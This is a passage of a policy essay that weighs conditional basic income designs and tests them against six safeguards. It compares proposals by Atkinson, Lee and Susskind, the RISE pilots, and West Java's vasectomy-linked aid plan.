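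A bonus of 100 a month, however, works out to about 2.30 an hour for 10 hours a week, and few people would accept that unless they wanted to do the activity anyway. One hour a week, at about 23 an hour, might be a reasonable trade, and it is also roughly the amount of volunteering that seems to help older adults. A government that wanted 10 hours would have to pay a larger bonus on top of the floor or accept that most people would decline.

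Checking might not be worth its cost either. If it cost 5 per adult per month, the payer would spend 500 to withhold 300 from people who had broken the rule, and would also withhold 500 from people who had not. If the whole payment were at stake, the same checks would look well worth their cost, which is one reason a payer might prefer the harsher design.

A frozen floor would lose value as prices rose, so the law should also cap the bonus at a tenth of the total and raise both together.

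### Objections to the safeguards

The obvious objection to a floor is its cost. In the example, the fully conditional program pays 92 of every 100 adults, or 92,000 a month. The program with a floor pays 99,200, about 8% more. Of the extra 7,200, 4,500 goes to people who met the condition but lost the money by mistake, and 2,700 goes to people who did not comply. The extra cost would be larger if a floor led many more people to stop complying, or if a condition kept many people from applying. A payer who counts those missing applicants as a saving is relying on paperwork to keep eligible people out.

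A floor could also weaken the incentive to work. In a randomized trial in Barcelona, a generous means-tested income made recipients 22% less likely to have a job after two years, seemingly because people with care duties did more care. That effect is larger than in the big American trials, and it would be a serious problem in an economy that needs the workers. The same trial found a smaller effect when the payment shrank more slowly as earnings rose. Means tests can weaken the incentive to work more than the lack of a behavioral condition does. Santens cites an estimate by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta that a single parent with one child in Washington, DC, would be no better off earning $65,000 than $11,000, because benefits fall away. A floor that everyone keeps does not create that trap, although taxpayers have to fund it.

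Supporters of conditions could add that a bonus of 100 is too small to change behavior. This is doubtful for school attendance, since the smallest payment in the Malawi trial raised enrollment as much as the larger ones. It is more plausible for work. Those who share White's view that people owe a contribution would also find a 900 floor too generous to anyone who could contribute but will not. The safeguards assume that the right to a basic living comes before that duty. A society that rejects this assumption could still follow the German court and make up to 30% of the income conditional, with help for hardship.

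The objection about choice is that if a poor man wants a vasectomy and would welcome $30 for it, banning the payment leaves him worse off. Radcliffe Richards would ask what he gains from that. People who would have had a vasectomy anyway do lose something. But a clinic can still do the operation free and cover travel and lost wages, while the state gives the money it would have spent on rewards to poor families regardless of what they decide. The ban removes the option of being paid more for giving up the ability to have children, and few people would ask for that option if the same cash came without the condition.

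The objection applies more strongly to the 30-day wait in the American consent rules, which restricts patients, than to safeguards that restrict officials, such as a quota ban or an assurance about benefits. Safeguards on officials rarely take anything from the people they protect, so a government should try them before it limits what people may agree to.

### Six tests

The safeguards reduce to six questions, worded so that "yes" is always the safer answer:

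1. Can a person who refuses still live on what is left?
2. Does the condition leave the body, reproduction, speech and politics alone?
3. Does it apply to people whatever their income?
4. Are the people who enforce it free of quotas and fees per case?
5. Does an impartial person hear the recipient before any cut?
6. Can only a public vote of a legislature change it?

In the table, "open" means the proposal's known terms do not settle the question. The last column covers West Java's original plan of April 2025.

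| Test | Atkinson | Lee | Susskind | RISE, as Santens reports it | West Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Enough left after refusal | Open | Open | Open | No | Open |
| 2. Protected subjects | Yes | Yes | Open | Yes | No |
| 3. Applies at every income | Yes | Open | Yes | No | No |
| 4. No quotas or fees | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| 5. Hearing first | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
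| 6. Legislature decides | Open | Open | Yes | Open | No |

It is unclear whether any of the five proposals would pass the enforcement tests, which the programs in India, Bangladesh and Arkansas failed. Proposals tend to describe the activities in detail without yet specifying how officials would enforce the conditions. A broad list of activities offers little protection if a caseworker's salary depends on the number of people cut off.

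Atkinson's proposal does best among those that would cover most adults. The activities on his list intrude on private life only in the case of care at home, and nearly everyone would be subject to the condition. People who refused could fall back on social insurance, but many forms of it require a record of paid work, which someone who reached adulthood after the jobs had gone would not have. A legislature could make the proposal pass the first test by adding an unconditional floor, perhaps by making 900 of every 1,000 paid unconditional. Atkinson might have accepted that, since he wanted the condition mainly to win votes, and a small conditional part could do that.

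Whether Lee's stipend is coercive also depends on existing welfare. He describes a respectable salary, so the stipend would be far above the safety net, and people living on the safety net might feel strong pressure to join. The stipend would still be much like an ordinary job offer if the safety net is enough to live on. If host organizations are paid for each volunteer hour they sign off, they will have a reason to sign for people who never come, and perhaps to make unreasonable demands of others.

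Susskind's scheme passes the sixth test because the community would decide through politics what counts as a contribution, but for the same reason it may fail the second. A community could decide that attending its church or having fewer children is a contribution. The duty would apply to rich and poor, but a majority would be judging a minority's way of life. The scheme would need a list of forbidden conditions set by a higher authority than the community, such as a national constitution.

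RISE fails two tests on its reported terms, because the benefit can fall to nothing and it covers only people on low incomes. Its requirements on hours and meetings do not involve the protected subjects, although Santens objects to its controls on spending. The states that run the pilots could improve the result without giving up the design by limiting cuts to 30%, exempting the part of the benefit meant for children, and keeping the right to a fair hearing that food aid recipients already have. The lifetime limit is harder to repair, because a hearing cannot help someone who reaches it after complying throughout.

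West Java's plan fails the most tests. Governor Mulyadi intended, on his own authority, to make aid conditional on a vasectomy, and only for poor husbands. Refusers might still have received national aid, so it is unclear whether the plan fails the first test. But Shofa Umrotul H., in *Indonesia dispatch*, lists several laws the plan appears to break. Indonesia's constitution protects bodily integrity, freedom from coercion and equality before the law, and the country has joined the UN treaties on civil rights and on discrimination against women. She notes that Mulyadi called the vasectomies voluntary, but argues that people who must choose between reproduction and survival are not free. Mulyadi announced the plan despite these legal protections, and the province changed course only after legislators and national officials objected.

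The 500,000 rupiah payment that replaced it does better because a man who declines keeps his other aid, but it still fails the second test. The province could meet that test by covering the costs of the operation without paying men to agree to it.
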